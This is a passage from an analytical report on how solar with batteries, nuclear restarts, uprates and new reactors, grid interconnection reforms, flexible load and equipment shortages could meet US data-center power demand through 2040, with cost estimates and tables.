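Tariffs also raise American prices. The United States doubled its tariff on Chinese solar cells to 50% in 2024 and raised the one on Chinese grid batteries to 25% in January 2026. In 2025 it added steep duties on solar imports from Cambodia, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam, where Chinese companies had moved much of their production. Panels are a fairly small part of the cost of an American solar farm, so batteries are the more serious problem. SEIA reports that an Ohio factory built for car batteries now makes cells for LG's grid batteries, and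 that Samsung planned to start making similar cells in the United States in October 2026. But most grid projects use lithium iron phosphate batteries, and China makes nearly all of the world's cathode material for them. Newkirk and colleagues warn that a trade dispute could delay construction.

### How fast it could grow after 2030

Solar may not get much cheaper. pv magazine (2026) reports that American solar costs have started to rise slightly after falling about 81% over two decades. Batteries are still getting cheaper, and BloombergNEF expects the cost of storing power in a typical four-hour battery to fall from $78 per megawatt-hour in 2025 to $58 in 2035, according to Energy Connects' *Costs of Big Batteries Are Tumbling and Can Boost Clean Power* (2026). If battery prices fall at the same rate, the Texas plant would cost about 9% less.

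Power from new combined-cycle gas plants worldwide cost a record high of $102 per megawatt-hour in 2025, compared with $57 for new solar farms with storage, according to TaiyangNews' *Battery Storage Project Costs In 2025 Dropped To Record Lows Since 2009*. Most of these batteries shift only a few hours of output into the evening, so the $57 is not the cost of round-the-clock power.

To power another 10 GW of steady load with solar each year in the early 2030s, developers would need about 45 GW of panels, 170 GWh of batteries and 300 to 400 square miles of land annually. At 70% utilization, this would support about 14 GW of new data centers a year, close to the yearly growth in BloombergNEF's forecast for the United States. The panels are under 5% of what the world's factories can make in a year, and about as many as the United States is installing in 2026. The batteries are three times what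 the country installed in 2025, but world battery additions are growing by about 70% a year, and even two more years of growth at half that rate would add more than 170 GWh to yearly output.

Most of these sites would also want around 10 GW of backup generators, so solar doesn't completely avoid the equipment shortage. But the generators would run only about a tenth of the time, so an owner can choose cheap machines that are too inefficient to run all year. Many data centers already buy diesel generators for emergencies, but air permits usually limit how long these can run, which may rule them out for a cloudy week.

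## Nuclear restarts and new reactors

Nuclear plants run at night and through cloudy weeks, so they avoid most of the cost of making solar power steady. American reactors average about 90% of their capacity over a year. But they take a long time to build. The last large American reactors took about ten years, though owners can reopen a closed reactor in three to five.

### Contracts for plants that already run

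Many of technology companies' largest nuclear deals are for power from reactors that were already running. Amazon has a contract for 1.9 GW from the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania. Meta has contracts for 1.1 GW from the Clinton plant in Illinois and about 2.1 GW from two plants in Ohio. These contracts total over 5 GW but add almost nothing to the country's supply. The plants' previous customers have to get their power elsewhere, whether or not the data center connects directly to the reactor.

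A contract helps electricity supply if it keeps a nuclear plant from closing. The Clinton plant in Illinois nearly closed in 2017, and Meta's contract starts in 2027, when the state subsidy that kept the plant open runs out.

### Restarting closed reactors

*US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (McDermott, 2026) reports that no commercial reactor is known to have generated power again after its owner began decommissioning it (taking it permanently out of service). Companies are now trying to do this at three American plants, with up to $4.4 billion in federal loans. The plants closed before their licenses expired, largely because their electricity cost too much to compete.

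| | Palisades, Michigan | Crane (Three Mile Island Unit 1), Pennsylvania | Duane Arnold, Iowa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 805 MW | 835 MW | 615 MW |
| Closed | 2022 | 2019 | 2020 |
| Cost | No total; federal loan of $1.5 billion plus state money | $1.6 billion, with a federal loan of $1 billion | No total; federal loan of up to $1.9 billion |
| Buyer | Two rural power cooperatives | Microsoft, for 20 years | Google, for 25 years |
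| Status in late 2026 | Fuel loaded, final tests ahead | Environmental review finished in September | Loan closed in September, inspections under way |
| Expected restart | By March 2027 under its contracts | 2027 | Early 2029 |

To restart a reactor, the owner has to rehire and retrain staff, repair the equipment, buy fuel and persuade the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, to restore permission to operate. *Nuclear Plant Restarts Show What Government Can Do With a Clear Mandate* (Larson, 2026) describes the three restart projects as following the same federal approach, so the owners of the later plants can learn from Palisades.

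Palisades is about a year behind its original schedule. Holtec, the plant's owner, had to repair cracks that inspectors found in 2024 in many of the tubes that carry heat from the reactor to the steam system. It began loading fuel in August 2026 but paused in September after one fuel assembly tilted. All 204 assemblies were in place by November 30 (World Nuclear News, *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart*, 2026). Holtec still has to test the safety systems, bring the reactor to normal temperature and pressure, and start the chain reaction. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said in October that the plant would restart before the end of the year (Combs, *Palisades power plant to restart before end of year*, 2026).

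Crane's owner, Constellation, says the project is ahead of schedule. In September it still had four requests before the NRC (World Nuclear News, *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart*, 2026). Federal regulators let Constellation avoid the wait for a grid connection by transferring 760 MW of connection rights from a plant in Philadelphia (World Nuclear News, *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project*, 2026). If that plant closes as a result, the region will gain much less firm capacity than Crane's 835 MW.

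Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists told McDermott that the owners aren't spending enough on safety, such as protection against more extreme weather. Jack Spencer of the Heritage Foundation objected to the federal loans, arguing that buyers already want the power enough to pay for it. A rough cost estimate supports Spencer's argument. If owning the restarted Crane plant costs $160 million a year (10% of $1.6 billion), that adds 2.4 cents to each kWh. Another 4 cents for staff, fuel and maintenance would bring the total to 6.4 cents, less than the 8.3 cents that Epoch AI assumes for grid power.

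The three plants total 2.25 GW. At 90% output, they could supply about 2.9 GW of data centers running at 70% of capacity, or 4% of the growth BloombergNEF expects in the United States by 2030. The cooperatives buying Palisades' power will also use it to serve homes and farms.

Few other closed plants can restart. Of the 13 reactors that American owners closed between 2013 and 2022, these three are in the best condition. Crystal River in Florida closed after its concrete containment building cracked, and San Onofre in California had faulty steam generators. At most of the other closed plants, contractors have already cut up major parts of the reactor. Replacing a reactor vessel is closer to building a new plant than repairing an old one, and the owner would still need a new license.

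### Getting more power from running reactors

Owners can also uprate a working reactor, raising its output by up to 20%. The reactor produces more heat, usually with more fresh fuel or slightly more enriched fuel, and the owner installs larger pumps, turbines or generators to use it. Uprates of under 2% may need little more than better instruments, because operators who can measure the reactor's power more precisely can safely run closer to its limit.

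In October 2026 Google agreed to buy power for 20 years to support 890 MW of uprates at 11 Constellation reactors (Patel, 2026, *Google Deal Backs 890 MW of Constellation Nuclear Uprates*). The uprates will cost $4.3 billion, or $4.8 billion per gigawatt, based on figures in Canary Media's *Constellation and Google go in on nuclear uprates*. That is over twice the cost per gigawatt of restarting Crane, but the sites already have trained staff and grid connections. The US government has also offered Constellation a conditional loan of up to $5 billion for uprates and modernization (World Nuclear News, 2026, *US government loan to support Constellation uprates*).

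A presidential order in May 2025 set a goal of 5 GW of uprates by 2030. The NRC has approved about 8 GW since 1977, so meeting the goal would require adding, in five years, more than half of what the NRC approved in nearly 50. Owners normally install new equipment while a reactor is shut for refueling, which happens every 18 to 24 months, and a large uprate can take several of these shutdowns. Some of the 5 GW will probably arrive after 2030.

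### Whether factories can make small reactors cheap

A small modular reactor (SMR) produces up to about 300 MW, compared with about 1,100 MW for a modern large reactor. Supporters want factories to build most of the parts and crews to assemble them on site, because workers who make the same part many times get faster and make fewer mistakes. A smaller project should also finish sooner, which reduces interest costs, and a utility can afford one without risking bankruptcy.

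But small reactors lose economies of scale. A reactor a third of the size still needs a control room, security guards and a safety review, and it uses more than a third of the steel and concrete. Engineers often estimate that the total cost of a plant rises with its size to the power of 0.6. On that rule, the cost per kilowatt of a 300 MW reactor compared with an 1,100 MW one is

(300 ÷ 1,100)^(0.6 − 1) = 1.68

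so the first small reactor costs 68% more per kilowatt. Factory production has to make up the difference. A common assumption is that costs fall by a fixed percentage each time the number of units built doubles.

| Fall in cost with each doubling | Small reactors needed to match the first large one |
|---|---|
| 5% | About 1,100 |
| 10% | About 30 |
| 15% | About 9 |
| 20% | About 5 |

The comparison makes small reactors look too cheap, because large reactors also get cheaper as builders gain experience. Thirty small reactors have the same total capacity as eight large ones, and the eighth large reactor would cost less than the first. If the cost of both types falls by 10% each time the number built doubles, small reactors stay 38% more expensive at any equal total capacity. They become cheaper only if costs fall much faster in factories than on construction sites. If costs fell by 15% per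 doubling for small reactors and 5% for large ones, small reactors would be about 12% cheaper after 9 GW of each had been built.

Learning that fast is possible, since the price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of cumulative production. But a panel factory makes millions of identical units, and no country has ordered even 30 small reactors of one design. French reactors became more expensive as the national program went on.

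Early cost estimates for small reactors are high. Ontario's publicly owned utility expects four 300 MW reactors at its Darlington site to cost C$20.9 billion, or about US$12.5 billion per gigawatt. The first is expected to cost C$6.1 billion, plus C$1.6 billion for facilities that all four share. That leaves C$4.4 billion for each of the others, 28% less than the first, and the utility still has to achieve that reduction. In Utah, the expected power price of a project with reactors from the American company NuScale rose from $58 to $89 per megawatt-hour, and the partners canceled the project in 2023.

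At Darlington's cost, nuclear power would come to roughly 19 cents per kWh, with about 16 cents for owning the plant and the rest for fuel and staff. That is below the 30–58 cents that a chip rental company could pay and still break even, but well above the 12 cents estimated earlier for on-site gas. An AI company might pay the difference for clean power that is available all night, but it is less likely to wait until the 2030s if gas engines can arrive next year.

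### The most advanced small reactor projects

| Project | Output | Licensing | First power | Slippage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darlington, Ontario | 300 MW, first of four | Construction license, April 2025 | 2030 | From 2028 |
| Clinch River, Tennessee | 300 MW | Applied in May 2025; NRC aimed to finish its review by December 2026 | 2032 or 2033 | Little so far |
| TerraPower, Wyoming | 345 MW | Construction permit; building began in April 2026 | 2031 | From 2028 |
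| Kairos Power, Tennessee | 50 MW | Permit in 2024 for an earlier version | 2030 | Separate test reactor moved from 2026 to 2027 |
| X-energy, Texas | 320 MW (four units) | Construction permit, November 2026 | Early 2030s | From about 2030 |

Darlington and Clinch River use the same design, a smaller version of a reactor type that utilities have run for decades. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, is developing Clinch River and can learn from mistakes made at Darlington. The other three companies cool their reactors with liquid sodium, molten salt or helium gas instead of water. These coolants can run hotter than water without such high pressure, though helium still needs some. Builders and regulators have much less experience with them.

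TerraPower, which Bill Gates founded, lost the main contractor for its Natrium nuclear plant in September 2026. Bechtel had worked on the project since 2020, but the companies couldn't agree on the next phase, which included full responsibility for construction. TerraPower said it would seek new bids and keep to its schedule (World Nuclear News, *Bechtel steps away from TerraPower project*, 2026). The plant is scheduled to start operating in 2031 (Bleizeffer, *Lead contractor pulls out of Gates’ Natrium nuclear power plant project*, 2026). Three weeks later, TerraPower still had no replacement, and it was unclear where workers would live in the nearby town of Kemmerer (Meadows, *Kemmerer Plans For 1,600 Nuclear Plant Workers In Limbo*, 2026).

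The planned workforce of 1,600 is equivalent to 4.6 workers per megawatt, slightly more than the peak of roughly 4 at Vogtle, the large plant in Georgia finished in 2024. This suggests that factories have not yet taken over much of the construction work. Later plants may need fewer workers, since much of the work on a first plant has to be done by hand.

*US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that X-energy's permit covers four reactors at a Dow chemical plant and is the first for a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor in nearly 60 years. The NRC (2026) counts it as the third construction permit for an advanced reactor that year. The permit doesn't commit the company to build, and Dow said in 2025 that it would decide whether to build only after confirming that the project could meet its financial targets. The reactors would also need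 a separate operating license. Their power and steam would go mainly to making chemicals.

Licensing is getting faster. *The NRC Put a Clock on Reactor Hearings* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter article, describes a November 2026 rule for contested license cases. The evidence stage, which has taken nine months or longer, should now take about four, and most proceedings should finish in 11 to 13.5 months. Saving five months is useful, but TerraPower's three-year delay was mostly due to fuel, and most of Vogtle's delays came after it was licensed.

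### Enriched fuel

Reactors depend on uranium-235, which makes up 0.7% of natural uranium. Enrichment plants spin uranium gas in centrifuges to raise that share to 3% to 5% for ordinary reactors, including those at Darlington and Clinch River. Reactors from TerraPower, Kairos and X-energy need high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which is 5% to 20% uranium-235. HALEU lets a small reactor fit more energy into its core and run longer between refuelings.

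Until recently, Russia was the only country that sold HALEU commercially. TerraPower had planned to buy its first fuel there, and it delayed its reactor's opening by at least two years after Russia invaded Ukraine. In the United States, Centrus built a pilot line in Ohio that makes about 0.9 tons a year. The Department of Energy has estimated that reactor developers could need over 40 tons by 2030, which would take the pilot line about 44 years to make.

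Fuel suppliers are reluctant to build larger plants before the reactors are finished, while investors hesitate to fund reactors without a fuel supply. The government has tried to solve this by promising to buy fuel, and in January 2026 it awarded $900 million each to Centrus and General Matter, a startup, to produce high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU). Centrus expected its first new capacity in 2029. That capacity could fuel a few early reactors, but dozens would need several more expansions.

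Ordinary enriched uranium is a smaller problem. Russia has supplied about a quarter of what American reactors use, and a 2024 law bans those imports completely from 2028. Enrichers in Europe and New Mexico are expanding to replace them.

### Large reactors after Vogtle

Georgia Power and its partners expected the two new reactors at Vogtle to cost about $14 billion and open in 2016 and 2017. The reactors cost about $35 billion and opened in 2023 and 2024. At $16 billion per gigawatt, they are among the most expensive power plants ever built.

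Vogtle's reactors are AP1000s, a design from the American company Westinghouse. Construction began before engineers had finished the detailed drawings, and factories delivered large modules late or with defects that crews had to fix on site. Few American workers had built a reactor before. Westinghouse went bankrupt in 2017, and the owners of V.C. Summer, a similar project in South Carolina, abandoned it after spending $9 billion.

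The next AP1000 should be easier to build, because the design is complete and Vogtle's second reactor needed considerably less labor than the first. China's first four AP1000s took about nine years each, and Chinese builders now usually finish large reactors in five to seven. But China starts several reactors every year and keeps its crews together, whereas many of Vogtle's workers have moved to other jobs since 2024.

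The 2025 presidential order called for ten large reactors to be under construction by 2030. That October, the government announced a partnership with the investment firm Brookfield and the uranium producer Cameco, which own Westinghouse, to build at least $80 billion worth of reactors. That sum would pay for four or five reactors at the $17.5 billion that each Vogtle reactor cost, or ten at $8 billion each. Brookfield is also planning to finish the two reactors at V.C. Summer, and the startup Fermi America has applied to build four AP1000s for a data center campus near Amarillo, Texas.

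An AI company can afford power at Vogtle's price, about 23 cents per kWh including fuel and staff, which is still below the break-even range for renting out chips. Deciding who pays if the project costs twice as much as planned is harder. Google's 25-year contract protects Duane Arnold's owner against a fall in power prices, but a fixed price wouldn't protect the builder of a new reactor from cost overruns. Utilities can pass overruns on to households, as Georgia Power partly did, but regulators may resist this when the customer is a data center.

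### How much could be new by 2040

The table estimates American nuclear capacity added after 2025, including restarts and uprates.

| | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official targets and company schedules | 7 GW | 20 GW | 60 GW |
| Past rates of delay | 4 GW | 8 GW | 14–20 GW |

The first row starts with the three restarts and the full 5 GW of uprates. By 2035 it adds ten large reactors (11 GW) and about 1.5 GW of small reactors, including the 500 MW that Kairos has agreed to develop for Google. The 2040 figure assumes that construction then speeds up steadily, at the rate needed to meet the government's goal of 400 GW in 2050, up from about 100 GW today. Builders would have to open about 13 GW of new reactors in 2040 and 35 GW in 2050, compared with the US record of around 10 GW in 1974.

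The second row assumes that owners finish 2 GW of uprates by 2030 and the rest by 2035, and that small reactors open three years late. It also assumes that the ten large reactors each take ten years to build, as at Vogtle, and so open around 2040. The low end of the range assumes that owners abandon half of them, since they abandoned two of the four AP1000s they started last time. Even this row may be optimistic, because it assumes that construction of all ten starts by 2030, as the government intends.

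Between 2030 and 2035, new nuclear capacity would therefore average 0.8 to 2.6 GW a year. If AI companies got all of it, it could support 1 to 3 GW of new data centers a year, compared with 23 to 29 GW for gas turbines on the earlier estimate. Nuclear power therefore can't do much to prevent a shortage around 2030, and delaying nuclear projects by a few years wouldn't make a shortage much worse.

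The range is much wider in the late 2030s, when nuclear power could supply about 1.5 to 10 GW of new data centers a year. The high end would cover two thirds of the yearly growth BloombergNEF expects in the early 2030s, enough to noticeably slow a taper in growth. To reach it, buyers would have to order dozens of large reactors, or hundreds of small ones, by the early 2030s. They would have to do this before anyone knows whether the first new designs work well or how much power AI will need when the reactors open.

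## Grid connections, permits and local opposition

A new reactor, solar farm or gas plant can serve a distant data center only after utilities connect both to the grid. The most data center capacity that utilities have connected in a year is 7.1 GW. Exceeding that record depends partly on paperwork and equipment, and increasingly on whether neighbors accept the projects.

### From application to power

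Power plants and large customers go through similar steps under different rules.

| Step | Power plant | Large customer |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The developer sends the grid operator a request, a deposit and proof that it controls the land | The developer asks the local utility for a number of megawatts by a certain date |
| Study | The operator simulates the grid with the plant running and looks for overloaded equipment | The utility checks whether its lines and substations can carry the load at peak times |
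| Upgrade costs | The operator assigns the plant a share of the cost of new equipment | The customer usually pays for its own substation; who pays for wider upgrades varies by state |
| Agreement | Both sides sign an interconnection agreement | Both sides sign a service contract, often with a minimum monthly bill |
| Construction | The utility builds the upgrades while the developer builds the plant | The utility builds the upgrades while the developer builds the data center |

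According to Berkeley Lab's *Queued Up* (Seel, 2025), the process for connecting power plants to the grid dates from 2003, when developers proposed fewer and larger plants than they do now.

When projects share the cost of a grid upgrade, one withdrawal can lead to others. Suppose five solar projects need a line upgrade that costs $100 million, so each owes $20 million. If two developers drop out, the other three owe about $33 million each. If that is too much for one of them, the last two owe $50 million each. The grid operator may have to repeat its studies after every withdrawal. Developers often can't tell what they will owe until they apply, so many apply for several sites and keep the cheapest, which slows the studies for everyone else.

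Data center developers also apply in several places at once. In Texas, ERCOT is tracking more than 438 GW of requests from large customers. Data centers account for nearly 89% of this, or about 390 GW, which is eight times the capacity of all American data centers at the end of 2025. The Energy Mag's *Texas Regulators Approve ERCOT Batch Process for AI Data Center Power Requests* (2026) puts total requests at more than five times the highest demand ever recorded on the Texas grid.

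### Shorter queues and long waits

The queue of power plants waiting to connect to the grid is shrinking. It held 2,061 GW of generation and storage at the end of 2025, down 10% in a year and down from a peak of almost 2,600 GW two years earlier, according to Berkeley Lab's July 2026 data, as summarized by the American Public Power Association. Developers withdrew more than 750 GW of requests in 2025. Interconnection.fyi's *Check out the Latest LBNL Queued Up Data (through EOY 2025)* (2026) attributes many of the withdrawals to the loss of federal tax credits and to decision deadlines at two grid operators.

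Most of the remaining proposed capacity will never open. Of the capacity that developers proposed between 2000 and 2020, only 13% was running by the end of 2025, and developers had withdrawn 75%. They withdrew more than 40% even of the capacity that had a signed interconnection agreement. The median project that signed an agreement in 2025 had applied well over three years earlier, and plants typically took more than five years to go from application to operation.

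Gas plants made up 253 GW of the queue at the end of 2025, 86% more than a year earlier, but only 18% of that, about 46 GW, had a draft or signed agreement. If developers abandon 40% of those 46 GW, 27 GW will open, little more than one year of the turbine deliveries estimated earlier for American data centers. Gas capacity in the queue has kept growing since. Interconnection.fyi (2026) counted 414 GW in August, close behind solar at 442 GW, although it may classify projects differently from the year-end count.

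The studies themselves show signs of improving. California and Texas each signed agreements for more than 30 GW in 2025. Wilson's *US interconnection queue reforms make impact as withdrawn capacity tops 1.8 TW* (2026) reports that seven regional grid operators dropped 460 GW from their queues between 2023 and 2026. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) finds that developers now give up on weak projects sooner. A shorter queue removes one cause of delay, though it doesn't prove that the remaining plants connect faster.

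### PJM and the federal orders

PJM stopped taking ordinary applications from new power plants in 2022 to clear its backlog. It has since reopened the queue, and now studies projects in groups and favors those ready to build. In June 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission between states, accepted a faster track for a small number of plants that can add a lot of capacity quickly, according to Troutman Energy Report (2026).

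PJM, a regional grid operator, holds auctions in which power plant owners are paid to commit to being available at peak times. The December 2025 auction cost $16.4 billion but still secured 6.6 GW less than PJM wanted for the year starting in June 2027. The price hit a cap that PJM had adopted after Pennsylvania's governor complained about rising bills. The cap protects households from higher bills but also weakens the incentive to build power plants.

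In its main action on data centers, FERC ordered the six regional grid operators it regulates on June 18, 2026, to justify or change their rules for customers of 50 MW or more (White & Case, *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules*, 2026). FERC thinks a connection study should take 60 to 90 days, whereas some operators need about nine months. It wants these large customers to guarantee a minimum payment toward the grid, so that other customers don't pay for upgrades if a data center never opens. Operators would also have to offer quicker connections to customers who agree to use less power when the grid is under strain.

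One of FERC's preliminary findings could make on-site power more expensive. Some large customers subtract what their own generators produce before the utility calculates their transmission charges, and FERC considers this unfair. A data center that keeps a grid link mainly as a backup might have to pay more for it.

The orders have changed little so far. They don't alter any operator's rules by themselves, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* (2026). Operators had 60 days to respond and could ask for up to 90 more. States still control retail rates, and FERC chose not to claim the wider authority over connections that the Department of Energy had proposed. According to Allsup's *Data centers aren’t getting the federal fast lane they hoped for* (2026), developers faced more fragmented rules than ever at the end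 of November.

Even if the operators comply fully, cutting a study from nine months to three saves only six months of a wait that can last years. The Next Web's *FERC orders a fast lane for data centre grid connections* adds that quicker connections don't create electricity. On the day FERC acted, the Trump administration paid $765 million to cancel offshore wind leases.

### Texas tries a batch

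ERCOT is largely outside FERC's authority, so Texas wrote its own rules. Utilities there studied each large customer separately, even when several wanted the same spare capacity. In June 2026 state regulators approved Batch Zero, in which ERCOT studies a first group of customers together and divides the available capacity among them. According to ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026), only projects that have made enough progress and committed enough money qualify. Under the draft rules described in Mondaq's *ERCOT's Proposed Batch Zero Process*, each customer would receive an allocation for each year from 2028 to 2032, but would lose it without a signed agreement, financial security and control of the site.

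The analytics firm Enverus estimated that 55 projects totaling 21.7 GW would qualify and that 37 GW would have to wait for a later batch (Haubert 2026, *ERCOT Large Load*). Adding 21.7 GW over five years would average 4.3 GW a year and more than triple the 8.9 GW of data centers that ERCOT served at the end of 2025. The estimate may be low, because CenterPoint, Houston's utility, expected 14 GW to be eligible in its territory alone (Walton 2026, *CenterPoint says 14 GW likely eligible for Texas’ ‘Batch Zero’ large-load interconnection*).

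On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott paused new data center connections until ERCOT and the state's utility commission had audited every request. Developers had to disclose their owners, finances, water use and effects on the community or risk losing access to the grid (Patel 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). ERCOT then missed its August 7 deadline for sorting the Batch Zero applicants and sorted them on September 3 instead (Soos 2026, *Recent Developments in Texas Data Center Interconnections*). It aimed to finish the audit by December. In November, the state's environmental regulators began reviewing data center permits again (Rains 2026, *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*).

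*Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026) reports a BloombergNEF estimate that the pause could delay 49.8 GW of projects and cost them up to $15 billion. That is up to $0.3 billion per gigawatt, or one to two and a half months of the profit from renting out chips. Companies can absorb such a delay, but it is more worrying that the pause happened in Texas, where developers hope to build when other regions are full.

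### Do the new rules work?

BloombergNEF reviewed grid connection policies in 17 markets in November 2026 and found that most were too new to evaluate. Requirements that a project be mature before it applies are common and easy to introduce, but there is little evidence that they speed up connections. There is also no evidence yet that Batch Zero has helped.

BloombergNEF found stronger evidence for requiring customers to put money at risk. It credits American Electric Power's Ohio tariff with cutting requests to 13 GW. (The 5.64 GW figure given earlier probably refers to a later stage of the same process.) But fewer requests don't show that the serious customers got their power sooner, which is what matters for AI growth.

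### Flexible load

Average American electricity demand is a little over half of the peak, so for most of the year flexible data centers can use capacity that utilities built for a few very hot afternoons and very cold mornings.

Imagine a grid that can supply 100 GW and whose demand peaks at almost exactly that. Data centers then add 10 GW of steady demand. They have to cut back whenever other customers use more than 90 GW:

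| Other customers' demand | Hours per year | Cut by data centers | Energy cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 99 GW | 3 | 9 GW | 27 GWh |
| About 96 GW | 12 | 6 GW | 72 GWh |
| About 92 GW | 60 | 2 GW | 120 GWh |
| Below 90 GW | 8,685 | 0 | 0 |

The cuts total 219 GWh, or 0.25% of the 87,600 GWh (10 GW × 8,760 hours) that the data centers would otherwise use.

In 2025 Tyler Norris and three colleagues at Duke University used real hourly demand from 22 parts of the American grid to estimate that new customers could add 76 GW of demand if they gave up 0.25% of their yearly energy. Ostrovsky notes that this is close to what American AI data centers might need in 2030. The cuts would come in about 85 hours a year and last around two hours on average. In almost 90% of those hours, the new customers could keep at least half of their load running.

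For the owner of a 1 GW data center, 0.25% equals 22 hours of complete shutdown a year. At $11 billion of annual rental income, that would cost about $28 million, far less than the $1.5–3.5 billion profit from opening a year earlier. Owners who can't interrupt their customers could install batteries. Four hours of storage at $210 per kWh would cost $840 million, or perhaps $84 million a year. They could also run on-site generators or move computing to another region. Norris told Axios that this variety of options is one reason flexibility has such broad appeal.

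Trials have so far been small. In 2025 the startup Emerald AI tested its software in Phoenix on 256 GPUs, which use well under 1 MW. It cut their power use by 25% for three hours while the most important jobs kept running. That is about the average cut in the Duke estimate, but the worst hours require much deeper cuts. Google has also agreed with utilities in Indiana and Tennessee to reduce some AI work at peak times.

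Uncoordinated cuts in data center demand can be dangerous. In July 2024 a voltage disturbance in Northern Virginia made 60 data centers switch to backup power at once, which removed 1.5 GW of demand from the grid. Grid operators therefore want to monitor flexible data centers in real time and be able to disconnect them. According to *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* (Trabish, 2026), utilities and data centers were still looking for common operating rules in June 2026.

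The country can also gain this 76 GW only once. After the first 10 GW in the example, another 10 GW would have to cut back whenever other customers used more than 80 GW, which happens far more often. In the Duke study, doubling the cuts to 0.5% raises the total only from 76 to 98 GW, and doubling them again to 1% raises it to 126 GW. At McKinsey's rate of almost 30 GW a year, builders would use up 76 GW in about two and a half years.

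Even that may be optimistic, because the estimate leaves out bottlenecks on particular transmission lines. Existing plants would also have to generate much more electricity. A steady 76 GW load would use about 670 TWh a year, around 15% of current American electricity use, and most of the extra output would probably come from gas and coal. Still, flexibility can help in the late 2020s, when it is most valuable because the turbines and transformers companies have ordered are still being built.

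### What reforms could add by 2030

RAND looked at 66 barriers to power supply in its June 2026 research and picked 17 that the federal government could help remove by 2030. It groups them under four headings:

| Problem | Examples of reforms | Possible gain by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow permits | Joint environmental reviews, use of federal land | 16–54 GW |
| Slow and costly grid connections | Sharing connections, easier replacement of old plants | 65–130 GW |
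| Underused transmission lines | Technology that lets lines carry more power | 0–7 GW or slightly more |
| Little use of backup and on-site generators | New rules for emergency use, demand response | 11–106 GW |
| Total | | 92–297 GW |

Grid connections offer the largest gain because many power plants rarely use their full connection capacity. A solar farm with a 1 GW connection doesn't use it at night, so a battery or gas plant at the same site could. The owner would still need permission but may avoid the full set of studies and upgrades. Because gas turbine factories are sold out, most of what developers could add this way by 2030 would have to be batteries and solar panels.

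Cheap sensors can add only a little capacity to existing power lines. Lines can carry more power when wind and cold air cool them, but many utilities use a fixed limit based on hot, still weather. The sensors let operators raise the limit on cooler or windier days.

Adding even 92 GW would more than double the 82 GW of net available capacity that RAND forecasts. RAND warns that its numbers are ranges, not precise forecasts, and that the reforms depend on one another. Faster permits achieve little if the plant then waits years for a connection. The high end also relies heavily on backup generators, which can cover a few peak hours but can't supply data centers all year. These generators probably overlap with the flexibility in the Duke estimate, so adding Duke's 76 GW to RAND's total would count some capacity twice.

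A plant that enters the ordinary grid connection queue in December 2026 and waits five years will open at the end of 2031. Reforms can add substantial power by 2030 only if they let developers skip much of that process.

### Transformers and transmission lines

New rules don't shorten the wait for equipment. In mid-2025 Wood Mackenzie put the average lead time for large power transformers at about two and a half years, and some buyers now wait up to five. High-voltage circuit breakers, which isolate faulty equipment, can take around three years. RAND found weaknesses in the supply of electrical equipment for grid-connected, on-site and off-grid projects, so developers can't avoid the problem by going off-grid.

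Building 30 GW of data centers a year would take roughly 300 large transformers, compared with the roughly 750 that all American buyers purchased in 2019. Electricity from a distant power plant passes through one set of large transformers at the plant and another near the data center. If each transformer handles 300 MW and each site keeps a spare, a gigawatt of data centers needs about ten.

The transformer shortage should ease in the 2030s. Transformer makers need special steel, copper and skilled workers, but not the single-crystal blades that limit gas turbine production. Their market is also safer, because utilities have to replace thousands of aging transformers whatever happens to AI demand. Hitachi Energy, for example, is building a $457 million transformer factory in Virginia and expects to open it in 2028.

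Long transmission lines are a harder problem. American companies finished almost 4,000 miles of high-voltage lines in 2013 but only a few hundred miles in 2024. SunZia, a 550-mile line through New Mexico and Arizona, took 17 years to go from proposal to construction, because a line that crosses many properties and jurisdictions gives many people a chance to object.

Texas has shown that transmission construction can go faster. Starting in 2008, regulators there planned about 3,600 miles of lines that could carry 18.5 GW of wind power from the west of the state to its cities. Utilities finished them by early 2014 for around $7 billion. The state chose the routes before developers had built most of the wind farms and charged the cost to all customers. Other regions could copy this, but neighboring states would have to agree on who pays.

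### Moratoria, canceled projects and lawsuits

A data center also needs local approval to use its land, and local governments have become less willing to give it. In September 2026 the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, home to the world's largest cluster of data centers, voted to pause new applications, according to a headline listed with DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. Data centers pay a large share of the county's taxes, so tax revenue alone doesn't guarantee local support. The Joyce Foundation's *Fresh Coast Data Centers Bi Weekly Update* (2026) lists moratoria across the Great Lakes states, including one in Minneapolis, and reports that cancellations rose at a record pace in the first quarter of 2026.

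Opponents blocked or stalled over $156 billion of projects in 2025, according to the same update. That is 3.3 GW at $47 billion per gigawatt including chips, but developers often leave chips out of the prices they announce. If these prices covered only buildings and power equipment, at perhaps $15 billion per gigawatt, the projects would total about 10 GW, more than utilities have ever connected in a year.

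Courts can stop projects that local governments support. In August 2025 a Virginia judge voided the rezoning for Prince William Digital Gateway, a plan for up to 37 data centers next to a Civil War battlefield, because the county hadn't given the public proper notice. A developer that loses one site can usually look for another, so local opposition reduces national growth by less than the capacity of the canceled projects. But moving delays the project, and the developer may have to go to the back of the queue for a grid connection at the new site.

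### Who pays

The most widespread complaint is about household bills. Latham & Watkins' *The Rise in Data Centers and Energy Bills 2026* (2026) explains that data centers can raise or lower them. For example, if a utility spends $2 billion a year on its grid and sells 40 TWh, the grid costs its customers 5 cents per kWh. A 1 GW data center that uses 70% of its capacity would buy another 6 TWh a year.

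| Case | Yearly grid cost | Sales | Cost per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| No data center | $2.0 billion | 40 TWh | 5.0 cents |
| Data center uses spare capacity | $2.0 billion | 46 TWh | 4.3 cents |
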